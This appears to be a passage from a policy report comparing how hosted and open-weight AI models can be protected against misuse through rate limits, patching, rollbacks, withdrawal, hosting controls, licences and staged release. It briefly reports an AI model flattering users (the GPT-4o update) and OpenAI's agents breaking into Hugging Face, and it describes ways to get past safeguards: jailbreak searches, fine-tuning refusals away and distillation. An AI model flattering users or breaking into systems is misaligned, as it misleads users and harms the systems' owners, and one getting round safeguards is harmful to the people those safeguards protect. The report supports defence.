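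To apply any of these limits, the operator has to count each customer's use, delay or reject the excess, and recognize when several accounts belong to one customer. If an attacker needs V requests a day and the operator allows L a day per account, the attacker needs V/L accounts. At its peak, the distillation campaign linked to Alibaba averaged roughly 850 requests a day per account. A limit of 100 would have forced it to use about 30,000 accounts instead of about 3,500. Rate limits therefore rely on identity checks for much of their strength, because needing more accounts is only a nuisance if they are nearly free but may be prohibitive if each requires a different person's passport.

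Anthropic has used volume limits against distillation and has also reduced what each account can extract. Developers who open a new API account can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation with Fable 5.1 while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning. Distillers had used that combination to copy the reasoning.

Spam, scams run through fake personas and automated searches for vulnerable computers also need volume, as do some attacks on a single target. If each of the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log had required one request to a model, a limit of one request a minute would have extended the attack from a weekend to about 12 days, giving the defenders much longer to notice it. A customer rate limit would have made no difference to this attack, however, because OpenAI was running the models itself.

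Rate limits cannot stop an attacker who needs only one reply, such as one containing the missing step for making a poison, because any usable service must allow at least one request. A limit that leaves a service useful for office work also would not have stopped Claude from drafting the orthopoxvirus grant application in about an hour.

Rate limits can still help indirectly when the attacker first has to find a bypass. If one wording in 2,000 gets past the safeguards and the operator allows 100 attempts a day, the search takes 20 days on average, and any failed attempt might lead to a ban. Once the attacker finds a bypass, a few answers may be enough. A safeguard that fails once in 2,000 attempts therefore protects more on a service that limits attempts than on a self-run copy, where the user can run an automated search overnight.

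Some limits have little to do with misuse. On Anthropic's Max subscription, vetted customers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 combined, and can then buy usage credits to continue. Someone assessing a hosted service should therefore check whether customers can pay to exceed its limits.

### What limits use of a self-run copy

People who run their own copy of a model can use it as much as their hardware allows, and anyone with money can buy or rent more hardware. Suppose one machine processes 1,000 tokens a second. A task of 100 million tokens would take about 28 hours, and 1,000 such tasks would take more than three years. With 100 machines, the same 1,000 tasks would take about 12 days.

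Figures published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 give a rough idea of the price. In its cyber tests, agents attempted long simulated attacks on computer networks, using up to 100 million tokens per run. The last column below multiplies the institute's figures by 1,000.

| Model | Access | One 100-million-token run | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Closed | about $85 | about $85,000 |
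| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | about $46 (estimate) | about $46,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | $1.19 | $1,190 |

These are the prices each developer advertises for its own hosted service. The institute ran the open-weight models through other providers and cautions that real computing costs may vary. Someone who buys a machine for a single project could pay far more per run than the table shows, while someone who already owns idle hardware might pay for little more than electricity.

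DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far than the others in the simulated attack, so 1,000 of its runs don't achieve the same result as 1,000 runs of Opus. Comparing costs on shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved every time is more informative. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. An attacker may therefore avoid the rate limit and pay less by using an open-weight model for work it can already do reliably.

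Money still excludes some people. Of the resources Zhang lists, a teenager with a gaming computer has some infrastructure but little money. They may be unable to run the largest open-weight models and could not afford $46,000. An established ransomware gang could treat the same sum as a business expense. A rate limit could hold both to the same number of requests per account, and the operator could lower it for a customer who looked suspicious, whereas the price of computing doesn't depend on the buyer's intentions.

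## What patching, rollback and withdrawal do, and what they need

Bans and rate limits make a bypass slower or riskier to use, but it still works. To close it, the operator has to change the model or the software around it. The operator can patch the fault, return to an earlier version (a rollback), or take the model offline until a fix is ready (a withdrawal), but only for copies that it runs.

### How an operator closes a bypass

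The operator first has to learn that the bypass exists. A researcher may report it, or investigators may find it in stored conversations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company stores conversations with Fable for 30 days partly to find bypasses this way, even though doing so harms its relations with customers.

Staff then try to reproduce the bypass. They need the exact wording, the model version and any files the user supplied, because the bypass may fail if one of these changes. They also need to know how much the bypass helps an attacker, which they can test by giving other models the same task.

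The quickest repair is often a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. A new filter takes longer because the operator has to train it on examples of the attack and on harmless requests that resemble it. Retraining the model takes longer still and can change its behaviour on unrelated requests. After any repair, the operator should check that it stops reworded versions of the attack and count how many harmless requests it blocks.

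Finally, the operator loads the repaired version onto its servers. Users don't have to install anything, and they can't keep the old version. Even for a closed model, reaching every user at once can depend on partners. When Anthropic brought back a repaired Fable 5 in 2026, it set a date for its own products but promised access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds only "as quickly as possible" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

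An operator that receives many reports of bypasses has to decide which to fix first. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The system would rate each bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

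### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is unusually well documented. The update made the model excessively flattering, and OpenAI responded with the same controls it would use against a bypass. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early use over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

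OpenAI therefore finished the rollback about four days after it finished the release. Detecting the problem took about half of that time. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's tests before release had missed the fault. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Casper and colleagues credit outside evaluators with identifying the problem, while OpenAI describes its own monitoring and user feedback. On either account, people found the fault by watching the model in use.

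Restoring the old version worked even though OpenAI didn't yet understand the cause. It later suspected that several changes had combined badly, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. However, a rollback doesn't stop a bypass that also works on the old version.

The fault had spread through the same central control, which gave everyone the flattering version within two days. Someone running their own copy of an open-weight model would have kept their chosen version until they decided to change it.

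### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government applied export controls to both models and barred foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both models for all users the same day.

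Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, but Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could get around the safeguards.

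Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to "recalling" a widely used model over one narrow bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. The company later tested other models on the same tasks. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

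These were Anthropic's own tests, and it had an interest in getting its product back. If the results are right, the suspension took little away from attackers. Kimi K2.7 belongs to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi series, which no order to Anthropic could affect. Attackers' alternatives also improved while Fable was offline. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* describes the arrival of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that reportedly matched Opus 4.8 at multi-step tasks.

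A bypass can work and still give an attacker little. Anthropic's filters have a wide safety margin, so they also block requests that are probably harmless, and an attack may unblock only those. Anthropic considers the Amazon technique one of these attacks. A universal bypass, by contrast, unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 when it announced the model's return.

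Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organizations (more than 100 companies and agencies, according to Bove). On 30 June the Department of Commerce lifted the controls, according to an Anthropic post quoted by Willison (2026). Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, about 18 days after they lost it.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but that figure doesn't cover attacks that nobody has reported yet. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

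Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most powerful models and to report serious bypasses quickly. Because the new classifier and the promises came at the same time, it's hard to tell which persuaded officials to lift the controls.

The suspension ended Fable 5's exposure much sooner than a patch could have, but it also cut off every legitimate user. The model had been available for three days when Anthropic withdrew it, while the repair and the negotiations took more than two weeks.

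A company that holds the weights can withdraw a model, but it may not want to. Bove cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) rightly says only that developers of closed models can restrict or block access "in theory".

### What an open-weight developer can do about a fault

OpenAI knew that it could not add protections to gpt-oss-120b or revoke access after publishing the weights in 2025. Before the release, staff looked for the worst case by acting as attackers and fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology, chemistry and hacking.

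OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the deliberately modified gpt-oss. Such a test is good evidence for a decision on the day of release, but it can't account for an attack that someone invents a year later. A developer can delay publishing the weights to test for longer, but it loses control of the model once it publishes them.

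After release, the developer can still offer a corrected version, but *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that nobody can ensure that users install it. Updating may also take a lot of work, since a company that has fine-tuned the old weights on its own data would have to repeat that training on the new ones and retest the result. Tse and colleagues add that a flaw in a popular base model can spread to the many products built on it, which may then all fail in the same way.

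Voluntary updates can protect the people who use an open-weight model, but they do much less for the people whom those users might attack. If a model flattered its users as GPT-4o did, a clinic running it would want the correction and might install it within days. But if someone found a prompt that made the model write ransomware, a criminal gang would have no reason to install the fix.

The publisher can also stop offering the old version. As Casper and colleagues note, this can make a model much less accessible, though existing copies stay in use.

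### How long each kind of model stays exposed

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much patching matters. Suppose attackers discover new bypasses at random times, at an average rate λ. A hosted service with no open bypass then stays that way for 1/λ on average. When a bypass appears, the operator takes an average time d to close it, and the cycle starts again. Each cycle lasts 1/λ + d, and the service is exposed for d of that time. In the long run, the exposed share is:

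d / (1/λ + d) = λd / (1 + λd)

On a copy that nobody patches, the first bypass stays open for good. The chance that at least one bypass has appeared by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). The expected exposed share over a period T is the average of this chance from the day of release to T:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If one new bypass appears each month and takes three days (0.1 month) to patch, the service is exposed about 9% of the time, while the unpatched copy is exposed for about 92% of its first year. The rates and patch times in the table below are invented to show how exposure changes with them.

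| New bypasses | Service, three-day patches | Service, one-month patches | Copy never patched, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 0.8% | 8% | 37% |
| One a month | 9% | 50% | 92% |
| Four a month | 29% | 80% | 98% |

The advantage of a hosted service depends on fast repairs. With one bypass a month and patches that take a month, the service is exposed half the time. The two cases above give some idea of realistic delays. If every repair took four days, as the GPT-4o rollback did, the service would be exposed about 12% of the time. If every repair took 18 days and the operator left the model running in the meantime, it would be exposed about 38% of the time. Neither case gives a typical value for d, because the first concerned flattery and the length of the second depended on negotiations with a government.

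The row for one bypass a year is useful for counting only serious bypasses. Suppose attackers find one bypass a month, but only one in twelve is serious, meaning it gives them something they couldn't get from another model. The Amazon technique wouldn't count if Anthropic's tests are right. Counting only serious bypasses lowers both figures, but the service with three-day patches is then exposed less than 1% of the time, while the unpatched copy is still exposed for more than a third of its first year.

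### How far the assumptions hold

The formula for the service assumes that no new bypass appears while the operator is repairing the last one. If bypasses can overlap and a separate team repairs each, the exposed share becomes 1 − e^(−λd). At one bypass a month, this hardly changes the result for three-day patches (9.5%) but raises it for one-month patches from 50% to 63%. If a single team repairs the bypasses in turn, one-month patches eventually leave the service exposed almost all the time, because new bypasses arrive as fast as the team can repair them and the backlog grows.

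Undetected bypasses matter even more. The delay d starts when an attacker finds the bypass, which may be long before the operator hears of it. Suppose the operator closes nine bypasses out of ten within three days but never notices the tenth. At one new bypass a month, the unnoticed ones alone would expose the service for about 42% of its first year. A figure like 9% is therefore believable only if the operator's monitoring detects nearly every bypass, since an operator can't patch a bypass it doesn't know about.

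An unnoticed bypass may still be less dangerous than a published one. If a single attacker knows it and keeps it secret, everyone else faces the safeguards, and the attacker can lose access if reviewers notice the account for another reason. In the calculation, this bypass has the same weight as one that thousands of people are using.

The estimate is probably too low for the unpatched copy, because an attacker can fine-tune the refusals away instead of waiting for a bypass. Exposure then starts almost immediately and lasts for the whole period.

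Using the same rate λ for both kinds of model also leaves out the faults that updates can create. OpenAI's April update introduced the flattery that the company then had to remove. A frequently updated service may gain new weaknesses as old ones are repaired, while an unchanged copy has only the weaknesses it started with, including any not yet found.

If the developer publishes patches for an open-weight model, some copies will be better protected than the table indicates. Suppose 80% of users install each patch as promptly as a hosted service would, and the rest install none. At one bypass a month, the average copy is then exposed for about 26% of the year. That average is a reasonable guide to accidents among ordinary users but a poor one to deliberate misuse, because people who want the bypass will be among the 20% who install no patches.

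The share of time a service is exposed also differs from the share of attacks that succeed. Even a well-run service that averages one bypass a month is extremely unlikely to go a year without one. An attacker who needs a single answer can wait for the next bypass and use it before it is patched. Someone who needs two weeks of constant help is much worse off, because a patch after three days would interrupt the work and force them to find another bypass. If they ran their own copy of the model, they could continue until they finished.

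### What the law can require

A law that requires developers to be able to shut down their models has to deal with copies they don't control. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have limited the duty to what a developer could actually stop (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). It would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, its developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly.

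The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, but it included the model and derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so the developer had no duty to shut down a copy on a stranger's computer. A company that published its weights could have met the requirement by being able to stop its own training and servers.

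SB 1047 dealt with the other copies before release. A developer had to assess whether its model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties, and take reasonable care to keep both the model and its derivatives from causing it. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not make the model available. For open weights, the bill thus relied mostly on the developer's decision whether to publish. It also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The sudden loss of Fable 5 makes that concern easier to understand.

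California's current law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 and is less strict. Developers' main duties, as listed in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), are to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share risk assessments, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the approach as structured transparency. Neither source lists a duty to shut down a model.

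New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also concentrates on published safety protocols, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the approval text quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting an incident with a model that someone else has changed may describe the limits of what it knows. This makes reporting more realistic, but it doesn't give anyone a way to stop the modified copy.

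Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act (published by the AI Act Service Desk) allows the European Commission, where necessary and appropriate, to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Unlike SB 1047's shutdown duty, the article has no exception for copies outside the provider's control.

The Act's definitions may soften this. *Article 3* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines a recall as "any measure aiming to" get a system returned, taken out of service or disabled. Under that wording, an open-weight provider might comply by removing its downloads and asking users to delete their copies, even if many refused. But the definition concerns AI systems, while Article 93 concerns models, so the same meaning may not apply.

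In the Fable case, the US government used export controls instead of an AI safety law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as an escalation in how the country restricts access to advanced models. The order took effect the same day because Anthropic and its partners still controlled the weights. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the government could still have ordered it, three days later, to stop distributing them. But by then people would already have downloaded the model about 300,000 times, at the rate Casper and colleagues give for gpt-oss-120b.

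## What hosts, download sites and staged release can supply instead

Publishing the weights ends a developer's control over the copies, but many people still get the model through another company. Large models need more computing power than most people own, so users often pay a hosting company to run one. People who run their own copy often get it from a download site. Hosting companies and download sites can both restore some of a closed service's safeguards for their users. The developer can also keep those safeguards in place for a while by making the weights the last stage of the release, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

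### Hosting companies

A hosting company runs the model on its own computers and keeps accounts and records for the customers it bills. It can therefore screen requests, ban people, check identities, limit use and fix bypasses, much as Anthropic can for Claude. If attackers find a prompt that gets past GLM-5.3's refusals, a host can add a filter without waiting for Z.ai. If Z.ai publishes corrected weights, the host can switch all its customers to them at once. Tse and colleagues regard download sites and the companies that deploy a model as the main remaining ways to check customers and monitor use after release.

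Hosting also makes filters harder to avoid. OpenAI has fine-tuned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models that check text against a safety policy. If a host runs such a filter on its own computers, its customers can't turn it off, whereas people who run their own copy of gpt-oss can leave it out.

A host that can monitor its customers may choose not to because monitoring costs money. A host that offers many models from different developers may also know little about each. Anyone assessing a hosted open-weight model should therefore ask the host what it records, who reviews the records and how quickly it acts on them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that companies distributing open-weight models commercially should bear some legal responsibility for foreseeable harms, which would give hosts a financial reason to look for misuse.

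Users can avoid a careful host by switching to a less careful one. Suppose ten companies host the same model and nine of them check identities. A customer who picks a host at random has a 90% chance of facing a check, but an attacker will look for the tenth company. The ten hosts together protect against deliberate misuse only about as well as the least careful one. Similarly, if one host bans someone, that person can sign up with another unless the hosts warn each other. Anthropic also offers Claude through several other companies, but it can refuse to supply one that ignores its conditions. A developer that has published its model's weights can control hosts only through the licence.

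Users can also run the model themselves instead of using a host, which is harder with larger models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up about 753 gigabytes, nearly twelve times as much as gpt-oss-120b. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each number less precisely, and Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* listed 37 quantized versions by early September 2026. But even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need about 377 gigabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. An attacker could rent a large enough machine, and the company renting it out would know who paid but not necessarily what the machine was running. Hosts probably have the most influence over the largest models, and they lose that influence as smaller models become able to do the same work.

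### Download sites and tracing marks

A download site has less control than a host because it can see who downloads a file but not what they do with it. It can still restrict who gets the file by requiring users to request access first. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some weights might in future go only to verified users for approved purposes, and compares this to restricted access to medical databases.

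Anyone approved for a gated download can pass the file to everyone else. If each approved user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, by accident or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with 20 users and about 63% with 1,000. Anthropic can close the account of a vetted customer who shares access to Claude Mythos, but nobody can recall a leaked file. Gated downloads therefore suit small groups of testers better than a general release.

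A download site can also remove a model. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers replace a withdrawn model with a safer version, so that people stop using the old one sooner. This should work for ordinary users who want the best available model, but the site has little time to act before copies spread. In early September, GLM-5.3's page showed 410,074 downloads over the past month. One person may download a model several times, but even a small fraction of those downloads would leave plenty of copies for someone to share.

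Removing an original model from a download site leaves its altered versions in circulation. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reported in May 2026 a software maker's unverified count of more than 3,500 models with refusals removed, downloaded 13 million times.

To enforce a removal, a site has to recognize the model when someone uploads it again under another name. Developers can hide an identifying pattern, or watermark, in the weights, and researchers can infer which base model a variant came from. Tse and colleagues caution that people can defeat both methods with some effort. The UK AI Security Institute expects the main barrier to using them to be building them into download sites. A watermark that survives still identifies only the model, not the person using it. A developer could put a different watermark in each approved user's copy to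 find out who leaked the model, but this would not recover the leaked copy.

Other marks go into the text, images or sound a model produces. The operator of a closed service can add them to each output before the user sees it. People who run their own copy of a model can skip that step, and they can use further training to remove a mark that the developer trained into the weights. The UK AI Security Institute still finds such marks useful for studying how AI-generated material spreads. They are much less useful against someone who asks a model how to make a poison, because the answer may never reach anyone who could check it for a mark.

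### Licences

A licence can forbid uses of the weights such as surveillance. Unlike a host's rules, it also applies to copies people run themselves. To enforce it, the developer has to discover a violation, identify who is responsible and usually threaten to sue. The risk of a lawsuit may deter a company with assets and a reputation, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous ransomware gang that is already risking prison.

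Many open-weight models have no restrictions on use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports such restrictions for about 21% of models. It also explains that developers can't just add them to a standard open-source licence. The popular Apache licence, for example, grants such broad rights that developers have no legal room to limit what people do with the model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which is similarly permissive.

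Even where a developer imposes restrictions, they tend to disappear from view as other people modify the model. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2.1 million model pages that were on Hugging Face in October 2025. It started with 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, traced 133,812 descendants that other people had made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing them, and checked whether each descendant's page still showed such a restriction.

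On the curve that Xu and colleagues fitted, the share of models that keep a visible restriction halves about every 1.31 steps, where a step is one model made from another. That share is about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. They also measured how often public information was good enough to judge which terms applied, or at least to see that a model's stated terms conflicted with its ancestor's. This was possible for 38% of models after one step. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh.

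Xu and colleagues compared this with ordinary open-source software, where each package has a machine-readable list of the packages it depends on. They started with packages whose licences scored 1 for restrictiveness and scored the licences of packages that depended on them. The average fell to 0.42 after two steps, then mostly levelled off instead of continuing towards zero. This suggests that model restrictions disappear partly because each new developer has to restate them by hand, and download sites could change that.

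The researchers simulated two rules that a site might introduce for models with unclear terms. Under the first, a model inherits its ancestors' terms. This made no difference when the site applied it to fewer than half of the unclear models, partly because many had no ancestor with known terms. The second rule also assigns restrictive terms to any covered model whose terms would otherwise remain unknown. When the site applied this rule to three-quarters of the unclear models, the average depth at which fewer than a fifth of models could be judged increased from seven steps to almost 20.

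Better labels would help honest developers learn what they may do, but wouldn't make anyone comply. A restriction can remain legally binding after it disappears from a model's page. Compliance looks poor where researchers have traced models into finished software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) reports that only 0.4% of code repositories kept the use restrictions of the models they relied on. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports 4.2% for applications, and advises rights holders who need compliance to add a contract or gated access.

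Licences may be more useful for controlling hosts than for controlling individual users. There are fewer hosts than users, and hosts are easier to identify and have customers to lose. A developer could allow commercial hosting only if the host keeps records and bans people who misuse the model. Such a licence would reduce the advantage of choosing the least careful host, although people could still run the model themselves.

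### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company had trained it further from the same base as GLM-5.2, and the model's hacking skills grew faster than the company expected. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%. On ExploitGym, a similar test with 869 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 within six hours, while GLM-5.2 solved 39.

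Z.ai decided to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Selected security partners first used the model in controlled environments. Z.ai then gave more users access and made the model available through its API. Other hosts had to wait as well. Qubrid AI, a hosting company working with Z.ai on the launch, told customers that it would offer the model once Z.ai opened access to partners. Z.ai published the full weights after the evaluation, and hundreds of thousands of downloads followed.

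Z.ai was less cautious with GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters. Flash became popular on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai revealed what it was. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published Flash's weights before those of the larger model. Whether this weakened the delay in releasing the larger model's weights depends on how much of that model's hacking skill Flash has, and the article gives no hacking scores for Flash.

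Staged release meant that while the model ran only on computers controlled by Z.ai or its partners, Z.ai could still have closed accounts, added filters or cancelled the publication of the weights. It could also learn from misuse of its API how people might later misuse their own copies. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, recommend staged or restricted release for models of intermediate risk and suspending release for those above a red line. If a developer discovers only after publication that a model belongs above that line, it has to rely on others to limit the harm.

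However, a chance to cancel a release is of little use unless some test result would lead the company to cancel. Z.ai announced the two-week delay before the tests were finished. The model card includes benchmark scores but no findings from the safety evaluation, so readers can't tell from the card whether the partners found anything serious or what findings would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private.

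The delay also gave defenders a head start. Z.ai offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers, and claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. It rated over 1,000 of them as high or critical severity, and some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. But users remain exposed to a flaw until someone writes a patch and they install it.

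Suppose a patch is ready on the first day, and half of the remaining vulnerable systems install it every 30 days. When the weights come out two weeks later, about 28% of the systems are safe, or about 15% if the patch took a week to write. Protecting 90% would take about 100 days from the day the patch is ready. These numbers are invented, and some large services update much faster, but the example shows why two weeks may be enough for a first round of repairs and far too short for the rest.

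Z.ai acknowledged in advance that it would lose control of the model once the weights were public. An attacker who failed to get early access only had to wait for the public release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous GLM-5.3 is. Three days after its launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". American and British government institutes found some contrary evidence in July, when they tested Kimi K3, another leading Chinese open-weight model. On 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most severe result. The most capable closed models did so on 20 tasks on average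 with their safeguards off. But GLM-5.3 scored well above Kimi K3 in Z.ai's ExploitBench tests, so Kimi K3's failure is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is safe.

### Whether open release can be safe enough

Kimi K3 prompted a public argument about open weights a few weeks before GLM-5.3 appeared. Its performance approached that of the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and reports suggested that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It had 25 signatories at launch, according to Lichtenberg (2026), and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

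The signatories accept that modified versions of an open-weight model are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that relying only on closed models creates a few single points of failure, which can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They expect a wide community of researchers to find weaknesses and build safeguards, as happens with open-source software. They also want protections to address demonstrated harms, instead of assuming that closed models are safer.

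The warning about closed models is fair, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face that same month. The comparison with open-source software is weaker, because attackers are no more likely to install the community's safeguards than a developer's patches. Waiting for demonstrated harm is also a bigger problem with open weights than with a hosted service, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

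Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He agreed with much of the letter and denied ever calling for a ban on open weights. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he rejected the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He acknowledged that the mandatory pre-release testing he proposes would be effective only if it were global, so China would need to take part.

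Testing of this kind could stop a dangerous release, but it wouldn't replace the monitoring that a model loses when its weights become public. Regulators could set a lower risk threshold for open-weight models to account for this loss, as Tse and colleagues propose, but the letter's signatories would probably object. A critic writing in Tech Policy Press says the American government's planned review of models before release appears to leave out open-weight models, and attributes the exemption partly to a campaign led by Nvidia.

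*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes a different case against restrictions. It compares weights to encryption software, which people can copy instantly, rather than to centrifuges, which inspectors can find. It argues that closing access alone pushes the problem into places that are harder to see and govern. The argument is strongest for abilities that open-weight models already have. If no open-weight model has an ability yet, a developer that keeps its weights private can still deny that ability to most attackers until another developer publishes a model that has it.

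Thinking Machines, the American company led by Mira Murati, took a more conditional position at the end of July. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes giving a limited group hosted access first, then opening that access to the public under monitoring, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Vetted defenders and researchers would get deeper access along the way. A model held back today could become safe to release later as defences improve.

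The proposal also includes an intermediate stage in which customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's computers. They can use their own data and training methods, but the company can still monitor them and revoke their access. Thinking Machines acknowledges that this allows more serious misuse than ordinary hosted access, though less than published weights. The company has a commercial reason to favour this stage, because it sells such a service, called Tinker, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes customization as its current focus.

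Before publishing the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines tested the models internally and gave four outside organizations early access. It also tested for the worst case, as OpenAI had done before publishing gpt-oss. It fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

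Judging a release by how much risk it adds to the models already available is reasonable for one model, but it can mislead when developers do it repeatedly. Suppose each release is allowed to add up to 10% to the existing risk and then becomes part of the baseline for the next. After five releases, the risk could be 61% higher even though each one passed. Tse and colleagues warn of this effect and advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

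Thinking Machines also expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier. It has not yet settled what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, what should halt the process, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. The European Union's voluntary code of practice encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users, because monitoring models after release is so difficult.

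## Choosing what "comparable safeguards" should mean

Developers share no standard for deciding when to publish weights. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model with dangerous abilities, but OpenAI may lower those requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without "comparable safeguards". An open-weight release is an obvious candidate because nobody can monitor or ban people who run their own copies. Whether the clause applies depends on what "comparable" means, which OpenAI doesn't define.

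### What OpenAI's clause allows

The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI sets two levels of ability in each area. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

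OpenAI may lower its safeguards in an area if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model there without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's own commitments. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. To avoid a race to the bottom, OpenAI added the condition that it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

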